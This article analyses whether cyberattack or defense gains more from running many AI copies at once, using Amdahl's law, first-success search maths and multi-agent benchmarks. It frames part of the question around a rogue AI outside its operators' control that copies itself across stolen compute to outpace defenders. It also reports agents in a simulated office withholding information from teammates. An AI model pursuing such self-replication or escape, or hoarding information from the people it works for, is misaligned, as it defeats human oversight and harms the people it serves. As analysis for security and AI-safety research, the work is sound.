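# Whether attack or defense tasks parallelize better across many AI instances

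## What it means to split work among many AI copies

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it, called instances, at the same time. Each copy has its own task and working memory. Adding copies increases how much work can be done, as long as there are computers to run them. Whether the extra copies finish a job sooner depends on the job. A thousand copies can read a thousand files in about the time one copy needs to read one, but they cannot make a server restart any faster.

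Extra copies may help attackers and defenders in computer security to different degrees because the two have different jobs. An attacker who will take any victim may need only one opening among thousands of targets. The defenders of those targets have to find the openings, fix them, and get the fixes onto every machine. Suppose both sides receive a thousand times as many copies. Whether they gain equally matters for ordinary cybercrime and for the more speculative danger of a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts for its own ends outside its operators' control.

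### Compute, speedup and Amdahl's formula

Researchers call the computing power used to run a trained model inference compute, to distinguish it from the power used in training. They usually measure it in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A token budget is the number of tokens a model may use on one task. Budgets in security tests have grown large. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed runs of up to 50 million tokens on self-contained hacking puzzles and up to 100 million on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to the blog post *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), one run of 100 million tokens cost $12,500 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected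 software makers in April 2026.

Speedup is the time one copy needs for a job divided by the time N copies need. If one copy takes 100 hours and ten copies take 20, the speedup is five. Most jobs contain some parallel work, which copies can divide among themselves, and some serial work, whose steps must be done in order no matter how many copies are available.

The serial remainder sets a limit, and the argument for this is older than the AI systems to which people now apply it. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in large computing jobs went on managing data, and that this overhead seemed to be sequential. Engineers might halve it, he thought, but would hardly cut it to a third. The overhead alone would then hold the gain from parallel machines to between five and seven times. His paper contains no equation. Gustafson (1988),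 in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote out the formula that now carries Amdahl's name. With s for the share of one copy's working time that goes into the serial remainder, and N for the number of copies, it is:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job takes one copy 100 hours and 10 of those hours are serial, s is 0.1. Ten copies finish in 19 hours, a speedup of 5.3. A hundred copies need 10.9 hours and a thousand need 10.09, so the last 900 copies save about 49 minutes. The speedup cannot exceed 1/s, which here is 10. If only one hour were serial, a thousand copies would give a speedup of about 91. The benefit of using a thousand copies therefore depends heavily on the serial share, which is hard to estimate beforehand.

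Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether Amdahl's formula holds for AI copies. They assigned twenty programming subtasks in advance to teams of one to five copies and varied how many subtasks depended on one another. Teams gained most when eighteen of the twenty were independent, less when ten formed a chain, and almost nothing when sixteen were interdependent. Even on the most divisible jobs, teams overall fell short of Amdahl's ceiling, though the shortfall was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models tested. Because the experiment stopped at five copies, it supports the shape of the formula more than any forecast for large numbers. The formula also leaves out the effort copies put into informing, waiting for and correcting one another, which can only lower the result.

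Human work can also be the serial part of a job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people who work with AI agents, using s for human thinking about the unfamiliar parts of a job. Extra agents speed up the routine parts but not the thinking. A security team that needs a manager's signature on every change has a similar serial part.

Gustafson objected to the assumption in Amdahl's formula that a job has a fixed size. People who get a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem in the same time, and the parallel part grows with the problem while start-up and loading do not. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs this way on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 200 down to 110, but they reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.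 Amdahl's version therefore applies to how soon a defender can close one particular hole, while Gustafson's applies to how many of its products a software company can check in a day, or to a criminal looking for any victim at all.

### Three ways to spend more compute

Somebody with ten times the compute can let one copy work ten times as long on a task, have ten copies attempt the same task separately and keep the best result, or give ten copies ten different tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a long run leaves room to explore and fix mistakes, while several shorter attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

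Most published experiments measure a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments give one run more and more tokens, and on the hacking puzzles all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) likewise varies the spending limit on one run when comparing attack tasks with defense tasks. These results aren't evidence about copies, because within one run each step builds on the one before, and a run with ten times the tokens takes longer by the clock. Copies make repeated attempts or take on additional tasks, and there is much less data on both.

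Some of that data comes from a further analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, who split a fixed total budget among up to ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. The average score rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 50 to 78 on a set of medical conversations. On three benchmarks in which the model works step by step inside a software environment, the gain was only 3 to 6 percentage points, and splitting the budget beat a single long run only near the largest budgets tested. Newer models also gained less from splitting. Breaking into a network resembles the software benchmarks more than an exam, but none of the five benchmarks covered security.

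Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found a case where, by contrast, more attempts helped more than longer ones. They tested an open model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a machine-learning task. Its average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, and keeping the best of several six-hour attempts beat spending the same total hours on twelve-hour attempts. McFadyen and colleagues' trend would suggest that stronger models make better use of a long run. How well more attempts can substitute for longer ones seems to vary with the task and the model.

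Extra attempts help little, though, if each one is too short. AISI found that no model it tested completed The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A total of 300 million tokens is enough for ten attempts of that length, but if it were split into a hundred attempts of 3 million each, on that evidence none would reach the end.

Repeated attempts also require that somebody can tell which attempt worked. A task is checkable if the agent can quickly test whether it has succeeded. Wang and colleagues chose only tasks with an automatic scorer. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of ten answers was correct, even where a user couldn't tell which one, and this makes the result look better than it is, especially on the medical conversations. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* describes the search for a working attack as "a clearly defined, verifiable search problem",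 and AISI reports that extra compute seems to help most in code, mathematics and security, where agents can check their own work.

Running more tasks at once is the simplest case in principle. If the tasks are independent, N copies do N times as much work as one, until the tasks run out or all of them have to pass through the same bottleneck, such as a single reviewer.

### One flaw, from discovery to the last machine

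A flaw, or vulnerability, is a software defect that an attacker could use. A flaw in a library, a piece of shared code that many programs include, may go unnoticed for years. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that developers reuse one another's code so much that a single weak library can expose every project that includes it.

If an attacker finds a flaw in a software library before defenders know of it, the flaw is a zero-day, and no fix exists yet. If a defender finds the flaw first, or catches an attacker using it, they report it to the people who maintain the library. The maintainers confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw), then test and publish the patch.

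Publication turns the zero-day into a known flaw, or n-day, which attackers can now learn about and which remains open on every unpatched machine. Each organisation then has to find out whether it runs the library, test the patch, get approval for it and schedule restarts. Lohn gives reasons for caution at this stage. Users tolerate only so many restarts, and a faulty update can do great damage, as when an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers in 2024 and grounded airlines. But he also thinks that defenders install patches much more slowly than they need to.

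Attackers exploit the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Lohn cites EternalBlue, a leaked tool for breaking into Windows computers that the makers of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks reused in 2017. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many machines did not have it. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warns that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch once a flaw becomes known.

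A flaw persists until every affected machine has been patched or taken out of service, which can take a very long time for some hardware flaws. AI copies might share much of the work during that time, but a patch must be written before anyone can install it.

### Two sides and two claims

For a rogue AI, the most important comparison is between sides of very different sizes. A small rogue AI would have whatever compute it could steal, buy or hide. The defender coalition of companies, governments and AI systems acting against it would have far more copies. Their contest would involve the same flaws and patches as one between a criminal gang and a bank, but an extra copy may help one side more than the other.

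A common claim is that attack divides well among copies and defense does not. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents make it worthwhile to attack thousands of targets in parallel, because each attempt costs so little that even a low success rate is profitable. They write that a shortage of skilled people used to force attackers either to concentrate on a few valuable victims or to rely on crude automated tools. They consider traditional, human-scale defense inadequate and propose that defenders build hacking agents of their own. *The Dual Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "Offense scales across weak targets", while defense has to work in each particular environment. Lohn describes an older version of the claim, in which attackers can repeat their campaigns until one succeeds, and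 a failed attempt does them little harm unless it reveals their methods.

Others hold that defenders gain more, mainly because there are more of them. Lohn notes that nearly everyone who owns a computer needs to defend it, and that defenders share what they learn, so a discovery in one place can protect many others. Defenders can also run large models on their own hardware, while an intruder in someone else's network has to use small ones or risk being noticed. Lohn adds that the stages of an attack often depend on one another in sequence, so one slow stage slows the whole campaign. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an "Automation Gap" that favours defenders and widens with the stakes, since organisations with more to lose tend to have larger networks and more data for AI to analyse. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues that defenders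 keep a system safe by using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers use to exploit them, which favours the richer side.

Some writers extend this to rogue AI. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) includes the thesis that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, a system that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the most powerful AI could copy itself until it held most of the world's compute, in which case the defenders would no longer be the larger side. Someone replying to another critic wrote that the critic's argument required an infinite amount of defense to match each unit of attack, and saw no reason why that should be so.

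## How finishing time falls as copies are added

The disagreement over whether attack or defense gains more from extra copies is partly arithmetic. Some jobs end as soon as one copy succeeds, while others end only when every task is complete.

### When one success is enough

Suppose each try at a job succeeds with probability p, and N copies each try once, independently. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 1 percent with ten copies and 63 percent with a thousand. It is below 100 percent with a thousand because in some rounds two or three copies succeed and in others none does.

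The average wait is the length of a try divided by the chance that at least one copy succeeds in a round of tries. If each try takes an hour and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, one copy waits 1,000 hours on average, ten copies about 100, a hundred copies 10.5 and a thousand copies 1.6. At first, N copies cut the wait almost N-fold. The gains then flatten because no copy can finish in less than an hour, and even ten thousand copies wait 1.0 hours.

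Computer scientists have long run searches this way. They use the name Las Vegas algorithm for a randomised procedure whose answers are always correct but whose running time varies from run to run. Someone starts many runs at once, and the first to finish stops the others. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out how much time this saves. Suppose every run takes at least a minimum time x₀ and after that has a constant chance λ of finishing in each unit of time. Then N copies need on average:

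expected time = x₀ + 1/(Nλ)

Adding copies shortens only the wait beyond the minimum time. In the paper's illustration, the minimum is 100 time units and the further wait averages 1,000 for one copy, so the speedup can never exceed 11. This is Amdahl's formula again, with the serial share equal to the minimum time divided by one copy's average time.

Truchet and colleagues tested the prediction on three puzzles, timing about 650 single runs of each and then running up to 256 processor cores together. One puzzle, from sonar and radar design, asks for marks on a grid arranged so that no two pairs are spaced alike. Its shortest run took 0.2 percent as many steps as the average run, and 256 cores gave a speedup of 290. The excess over 256 could be chance, since each parallel figure averages only 50 runs. Earlier researchers had found that the speedup on this puzzle was linear up to 8,192 cores.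 Another puzzle asks for a series of 700 notes in which no interval between neighbours repeats. Its shortest run took about 1 percent as many steps as the average, which caps the predicted speedup at 91. For 256 cores, the formula predicted a speedup of 67, and the measured speedup was 48.

A minimum run time of only 1 percent of the average is enough to waste most of 256 cores. The speedup for attacks therefore depends on how long the shortest successful attempt takes compared with the average one. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is a large minimum of this kind.

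The formula also assumes that a run's prospects don't worsen as it goes on. But a copy that reaches a dead end may stay stuck there, and this can happen to every one of a thousand copies. *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) reports robot path-planning problems that independent parallel copies never solved, while strategies that cut runs short and started again succeeded in most attempts. On easier problems, where the plain copies always finished, restarting was four to eight times faster. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman analysed such restarts in 1993. One simple rule is to draw a time limit at random, with short limits far more likely than long ones, run until the limit, and then start again.

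When one copy finishes, the others can safely stop only if success can be checked. If someone has to check each claimed success, the time that takes counts toward the finishing time.

### When every task must finish

Suppose a job consists of M separate tasks of t hours each, and all of them have to finish. Wang, Joshi and Wornell (2019) describe computing frameworks that divide large jobs among machines in this way. One copy needs M × t hours, and N copies need about M × t / N, until there are as many copies as tasks. Past that point, the job takes as long as its slowest task, plus any serial work all the tasks share.

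When a job needs every task finished, it has to wait for the slowest one, which can take much longer than the average. Suppose 1,000 tasks average two hours each but vary in the same random way as the searches above, with no minimum time. With a copy on each task, the last one finishes after about 15 hours on average, so a thousand copies give a speedup of about 134. About 950 of the tasks are complete after six hours, and the last fifty take up the other nine hours. The same variation shortens a job that needs only one success, because it can stop when the fastest copy succeeds.

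An operator can recover some of that time by assigning idle copies to the late tasks and using the first successful result for each. This helps when a fresh start has a real chance of finishing sooner, but not when a task is slow because a server takes six hours to run its tests.

### A worked race

These numbers are invented to compare the two calculations. Each of the attacker's copies has a 0.1 percent chance of finding an opening in each one-hour try. The defender has 1,000 flaws that take exactly two hours each to fix, followed by a single 72-hour test and rollout for all the fixes. The table gives the average hours to finish, including a version in which the attacker, once inside, still has 20 hours of work that must be done in order.

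| Copies on each side | Attacker finds an opening | Opening plus 20 hours of sequential work | Defender fixes and rolls out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 2,072 |
| 10 | 100 | 120 | 272 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 30.5 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 74 |

The amount of work that must be done in sequence affects the speedup here more than whether the task is attack or defense. With a thousand copies, the attacker finds an opening 632 times faster than with one, while the defender finishes only 28 times faster. But the attacker also has 20 hours of sequential work, which would add little to one copy's total time but cuts the speedup with a thousand copies from 632 to 47. If the defender's rollout took 10 hours instead of 72, a thousand copies would finish the defense in 12 hours, a speedup of about 168. The defender would then have both the larger speedup and the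 earlier finish.

In a race, the two sides should also be compared by finishing time rather than speedup. A defender with ten flaws to fix and a four-hour rollout takes 24 hours with one copy and 6 hours with ten, a speedup of four. That defender still finishes before an attacker who has a speedup of 47 but needs 21.6 hours.

A defender who is faster on average can still lose often. Suppose the attacker has ten copies and the defender a thousand. The attack then takes 120 hours on average and the defense 74. But the attacker finishes first if it finds the opening within 54 hours. Ten copies make 540 tries in that time, which gives them a 42 percent chance. Even a single copy has about a 5 percent chance. The attacker's finishing time in this example depends mostly on luck, while the defender's is nearly fixed.

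### Copies that repeat one another

The first-success formula holds only if tries are independent. Tries by copies of one model given the same instructions are not, because the copies tend to read the same files first and have the same ideas about what is wrong with them. If 1,000 copies make only 50 distinct tries an hour, the chance of an opening in any hour is 4.9 percent instead of 63 percent, and the first success takes about 20 hours instead of 1.6. The whole attack in the race above would then take about 40 hours.

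The overlap between the work of real copies is only partly known. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had several models each scan the same software twice for flaws. Depending on the model, 35 to 83 percent of the flaws found in either scan were found in both. The second scan therefore added between a tenth and a half to the confirmed list. A fully independent search of a large pool of flaws would have nearly doubled it.

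*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran five identical scans and compared the results with a reference list from a commercial scanning tool. Of the 158 listed flaws that models found in at least one scan, 134 appeared in all five, so repeating the scan added little for those. The models also filed 161 reports that matched nothing on the list, and half of these appeared in only one scan. Most of the variation between copies was in these unmatched reports, which are doubtful but could include real flaws that the commercial tool missed.

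Running more copies can stop helping. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They succeeded on 56 in one run and 52 in the next. If every flaw had been equally hard and the runs independent, the two runs together should have reproduced about 79 flaws, but they reproduced 63. A third attempt at the failures added one more, and further attempts added none. The average success rate combined flaws that the agents could nearly always reproduce, some that depended on luck, and 36 that they never reproduced. Extra copies help only with those that depend on luck. An average of 0.1 percent per try, like the attacker's in the race, could likewise include many targets where the chance is zero.

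Something similar happens in fuzzing, an older and cheaper method that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used data from almost 300 open-source programs and found that twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same time required a multiple of the machines needed for the previous one, because the easy bugs are found first and p is smaller for the next. They obtained the results for larger numbers of machines by rescaling the timings of ordinary runs and assumed that the machines lose no time to coordination, so the true number of machines needed is, if anything, higher.

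An operator can reduce the overlap by dividing the search in advance. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told each copy to concentrate on a different file, because otherwise the copies risked finding the same bug hundreds of times. Another copy had first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and the search started with the highest-ranked files. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a serious 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so an operator searching this way has to pay for all of them.

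Correlation does more damage when copies vote on an answer. Statisticians convert N correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective N = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two opinions, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this correction to teams of AI agents, whose answers tend to converge after they talk to one another. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) derives the same limit from a simplified model in which all lines of reasoning share one source of error. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a ρ of about 0.7 between forecasts from copies of one model. Any number of copies from 5 to 40 was equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their accuracy was no better than one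 copy's. Mixing two model families raised the effective number to about 2.3.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also links results to an estimate of how many independent sources of information a team contains. Among four set-ups in which agents voted, the estimate ranged only from 1.20 to 1.52. Accuracy was 81.3 percent in the set-up with the lowest estimate and 87.5 percent in the one with the highest, but it did not rise steadily between them, as a set-up with an estimate of 1.25 beat one with 1.35.

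A thousand attacking copies may count as more than 1.4, because the formula describes how much an average of opinions improves. Averaging drowns out the one copy with an odd idea, which may be the copy that succeeds in a search for an opening. The voting result applies more directly to a defender who asks many copies whether an alarm is real, since they may all be wrong together.

### Best shot, weakest link and total effort

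Economists met a related problem in studying public goods such as flood defenses, which protect everyone whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of protection may be the smallest or the largest contribution, rather than the sum of all contributions, as economists had usually assumed. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with city walls. Under total effort, safety depends on the combined work of all the builders; under weakest link, on the lowest point of the wall; and under best shot, on the highest of several walls.

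*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models defense as a weakest-link activity, in which the defender must hold every front, and attack as a best-shot one, in which the attacker needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if defending is easier than attacking at each of them, and defenders sometimes give up without a fight.

Varian's best-shot model fits attacking AI copies less well than it seems to. In his model, only the most motivated contributor does anything, because effort below the maximum adds nothing. Adding contributors would not help if they all performed identically every time. A thousand copies of one AI model help an attacker only because their tries turn out differently, so correlation between tries greatly reduces the benefit of adding copies.

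Varian found that under the weakest-link rule, systems become less reliable as more people share responsibility for them. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome, and that person's effort determines how reliable the whole system is. When all the contributors are alike, adding more of them makes no difference. So the result is a warning about networks that depend on a thousand separate organisations, some of them careless, whereas a single company running a thousand copies of one model can move copies to wherever its defense is weakest.

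Some defenses don't need to hold everywhere. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) modeled networks with redundancy, which keep running if any one target survives. The attacker has to win every target, and so attacks all of them. Against a network with no redundancy, the attacker picks a single target at random. Similarly, if a company has good backups in several places, an attacker who wants to destroy its data finishes only when every copy is destroyed.

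Defense in depth, the practice of placing several protections one behind another, has a similar effect. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives an example with three layers, each of which an attacker gets past 10 percent of the time. A single route through all three then works 0.1 percent of the time. With 100 such routes, the chance that at least one works is 9.5 percent, so adding routes helps the attacker while adding layers helps the defender. The probabilities are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, one stolen administrator password gets an attacker through several layers.

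Those figures are for a single attempt on each route, but copies can make many attempts. If each failure sends the attacker back to the start, one copy making one-hour tries needs 1,000 hours on average to pass all three layers. If the attacker keeps its progress after beating each layer, it needs ten tries per layer on average, or 30 hours in all. A thousand independent copies would almost certainly beat each layer within an hour, and all three in three hours. Against that many copies, layers that can be beaten one at a time add only a few serial steps. The layers regain their multiplying effect when the defender limits tries, for example by shutting out an intruder after a few failures.

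Detection reverses the usual roles, because the defender is the one who needs only a single success. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, observed that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder, and that discovery becomes likelier as the intrusion spreads to more systems. He added that this depends on being able to see what happens on those systems, which security teams often don't control. When defenders can see that activity, the first-success formula applies to them. If each of the 20 sequential hours in the race carried a 5 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of discovery before the end would be 64 percent.

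Finally, fixing flaws often depends more on total effort than on the weakest link. Suppose the 1,000 flaws in the race are equally easy to find and the defender has removed 900 of them. The attacker's chance per try falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, and a thousand copies take 10.5 hours to find an opening instead of 1.6. A defender who releases fixes in batches therefore gains time long before the last fix is ready. The defender gains less time if the 100 remaining flaws are the easiest to find, and more if its copies removed the easiest ones first.

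## What coordination costs when copies work together

The calculations so far leave out the work of dividing a job among copies and combining their results. They are roughly right when each copy works on its own target, but not when copies need one another's results.

A single copy repairing a program remembers what it read and why it made each change. If ten copies share the repair, they have to pass that knowledge to each other in messages, which leave out most of what each copy saw. While one copy rewrites a function, another may still be writing code that relies on the old version. If one copy misunderstands the function and tells the rest, they may all build on its mistake.

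Even short messages add up. Suppose a job contains 1,000 hours of work that divides perfectly, and a coordinating copy needs one minute to read each worker's report. With N workers, the finishing time in hours is:

time = 1,000/N + N/60

A hundred workers finish in 11.7 hours, and 245 workers, the fastest number, finish in 8.2. A thousand workers take 17.7 hours because the coordinator spends nearly 17 hours reading their reports. Under Amdahl's formula, extra workers eventually stop helping, but here adding workers beyond 245 slows the job. An operator can reduce the delay by adding a layer of coordinators. If 32 of them each read about 31 reports and a chief coordinator reads their 32 summaries, a thousand workers finish in about two hours, provided the summaries keep everything that matters.

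### One agent or a team on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models, one of six benchmarks and one of five ways of organising the work. They kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

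In an independent team, the agents had no contact, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A centralized team had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results. Agents in a decentralized team debated one another, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and some direct contact between members. The table shows the change in score, relative to a single agent, for the worst and best kind of team on each benchmark.

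| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Teams did best where the work split into separate lines of research. On the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third judged the effect on operations. On the planning tasks, agents had to make objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work.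 The agents' messages also used up budget they could have spent on reasoning.

Across all benchmarks and team types, teams scored an average of 0.3 percent worse than single agents. But Kim and colleagues measured success for a fixed amount of computing, not finishing time. A team that matches a single agent's score could still be useful if it finishes sooner.

They also fitted a statistical model to predict scores from the AI model's strength, the task and measurements of coordination. Its R-squared was only 0.373 on configurations held out of the fit. A simpler version that used just the AI model's strength, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measurements added very little. The full model picked the best of the five arrangements in 87 percent of held-out cases, but those cases came from benchmarks used in the fit, and it predicted scores poorly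 on a new benchmark.

The most robust result was that adding agents rarely helped where a single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This rule held for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with the software-repair or command-line benchmark. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. If the rule still holds, today's models pass the threshold on more tasks, and teams are worth using mainly on the harder ones.

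### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much teams amplify errors compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, and 4.4 for centralized teams. Their explanation is that a coordinator catches mistakes before they reach the final answer, while independent teams pass them along.

These figures sound worse than they are. They estimate, from the agents' working records, the extra work that coordination failures cause. Errors were amplified by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3 when measured by failed tasks. Error amplification also had no significant effect on scores once the statistical model controlled for the other coordination measurements.

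Kim and colleagues' explanation also depends on unchecked mistakes reaching the combined answer. A copy that searches for a flaw and can check whether it has found one wastes computing power when it fails, but it does not affect the other copies' results. The 17.2 figure therefore has little bearing on a search for flaws and is more relevant to a team that has to merge a hundred opinions about what happened on a network.

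### Sharing what each copy knows

In many jobs, no copy starts with all the facts. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the input of 30 programming problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents and compared the teams with a single copy that received the whole input. The easiest problems needed only a total or a maximum. In a middle group, each agent depended mostly on its neighbours' data. The hardest problems, such as sorting a long list, could require data from every agent.

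With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two succeeded 15 percent less often than a single copy on the easiest problems, 31 percent less often on the middle group and 49 percent less often on the hardest. For teams of fifty, the drops were 46, 80 and 100 percent. The inputs grew with the team, and the single copy's success rate on the easiest problems fell from 97 to 33 percent. Dividing the work ought to help when a single copy struggles like this, but the team of fifty succeeded only 18 percent of the time.

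The agents usually sent their messages along sensible routes but then failed to combine what they received. Some answered before hearing from enough of the others, and some had all the data but miscalculated. In one run with a hundred agents, the team gave twelve different answers to the same checksum problem. Liu and colleagues tested only three open models and scored each run by the share of agents that ended with the complete answer, although a real team often needs only one member to reach it.

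Agents may also keep information to themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) simulated an office in which ten agents needed facts held by others. Agents could send facts without penalty, and the instructions told them all to maximise the group's revenue. A simple policy of asking, sending and submitting completed 204 tasks, while teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 and teams of OpenAI's o3 only 34. When the software answered all requests automatically, the o3 teams reached 95 percent of the ceiling, so they had fallen short mainly because they withheld information. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled their output.

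Yadav and colleagues then doubled the team to twenty agents. Seven of the eight models completed more tasks in total, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 161 to 293. But the share of ready tasks that agents submitted fell for all eight, from 99.8 to 73 percent for Gemini. Output per agent fell for six models. The other two, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, had started with the lowest totals.

### How much better organisation can recover

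Some of this loss comes from poor organisation. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, identify two costs that a single agent avoids. Parallel workers spend effort rediscovering what the coordinator already knows, which Lin and colleagues call re-exploration, and somebody then has to reconcile the workers' results, which they call alignment. Their rule is to run a group of tasks in parallel only if:

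sum of all task costs > longest task + re-exploration + alignment

Four tasks of 30, 20, 20 and 10 minutes take 80 minutes one after another. In parallel they take 30 minutes, the length of the longest task, so splitting them saves time only if the two overheads together add less than 50 minutes.

Lin and colleagues' system estimates coordination costs in output tokens, because the model they tested predicted the length of its work much better than the time it would take. Each worker starts from a copy of the coordinator's session, and the coordinator writes down shared conventions before the workers begin. The system runs a group of tasks in parallel only when its estimate for running them serially is more than 1.9 times its estimate for running them in parallel.

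On nine jobs, including games, a shop website and technical documents, the system finished 2.6 times faster on average than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its work was of similar quality. When Lin and colleagues switched off the scheduling rule on four of the jobs and ran every eligible group in parallel, output per second fell by 32 percent. In a mathematics reference book, six chapters ran well in parallel, but four appendices full of cross-references finished faster when run one after another. The rule doesn't account for time spent waiting on tools, which could matter a lot in security work, where agents often wait for programs to build or tests to run.

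*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) takes its title from Frederick Brooks's book on why adding people to a software project can slow it down. Wu, Liang and Hu gave eight web-development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, while total token use kept rising. Tokens per agent is a weak measure of efficiency because it includes neither quality nor time.

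One proposed remedy is a team in which specialists report to a coordinator. If 100 agents can all talk to each other, there are 4,950 possible links, while a coordinator with 99 specialists needs only 99. In tests, a team with a coordinator completed 86 percent of the required functions, against 82 percent for Claude Code, and used about as many tokens. It took 215 seconds on average against 160, though most of the extra time came from one task.

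### Copies of one model converge

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a bug hunt by 45 agents. The hunt went well for the team, and the clearest convergence appeared in other experiments. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training site, nevertheless drew from the study the lesson that agents "converge far too easily".

In the bug hunt, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each had its own machine, the same instructions and access to a shared forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's finds were outside the code assigned to the separate agents, and within that code the two methods found similar numbers per token. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they had only 12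 finds in common, though that is more than half of what the separate agents found. The team's advantage seems to have come from choosing where to look. Its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

Agents tended to converge when they had a free choice. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their code branch the same name. In another, Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. A third group had to share a system with limited capacity. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

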